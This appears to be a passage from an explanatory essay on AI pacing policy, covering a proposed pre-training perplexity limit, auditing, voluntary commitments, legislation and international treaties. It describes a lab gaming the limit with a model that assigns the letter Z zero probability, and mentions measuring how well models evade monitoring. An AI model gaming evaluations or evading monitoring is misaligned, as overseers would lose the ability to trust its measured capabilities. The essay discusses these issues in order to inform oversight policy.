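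Labs could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero. Its perplexity on ordinary English would be infinite, so it would pass any limit. Auditors would easily catch this trick, but might miss subtler ones unless they could read a lab's training methods and data. Larsen and colleagues also worry that if researchers keep finding better training methods while the limit holds, a lab that breaks it, or anyone who steals the methods, could catch up with the old trend very quickly.

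They would still welcome the limit, because it would provide more time and labs could improve the standard later. Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. A lab would find it harder to look weak on all of these at once, but several of these measures would require outsiders to test its unreleased models.

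Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, name anyone to check it or set a penalty for breaking it. The advocacy group ARI (2026) and other organisations objected in a letter to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and called for binding standards and independent audits. The White House has since given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies and letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed similar principles for legislation, including evaluators with the same access as employees (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

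A national law would bind every American lab and remove the antitrust problem, but it wouldn't bind a lab in China. If only one side holds back, it gets 4 and the other gets 12, just as it would without a law. A treaty would need a measure that rival governments can check without trusting each other. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can verify a perplexity score, but a limit on chips wouldn't cover improvements in how labs use them.

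Delay has drawbacks even if every country takes part. For example, a model that a lab holds back can't help find new medicines. And under a limit on new models, the pump maker could still let an agent already on sale place every order. The limit would slow the growth of the work AI can do cheaply, which would give people time to get better at checking that work. But they would still need a reason to use the time that way, and the pump maker's engineers will get one only if their employer, its insurer or a court makes unchecked work more expensive than checked work.
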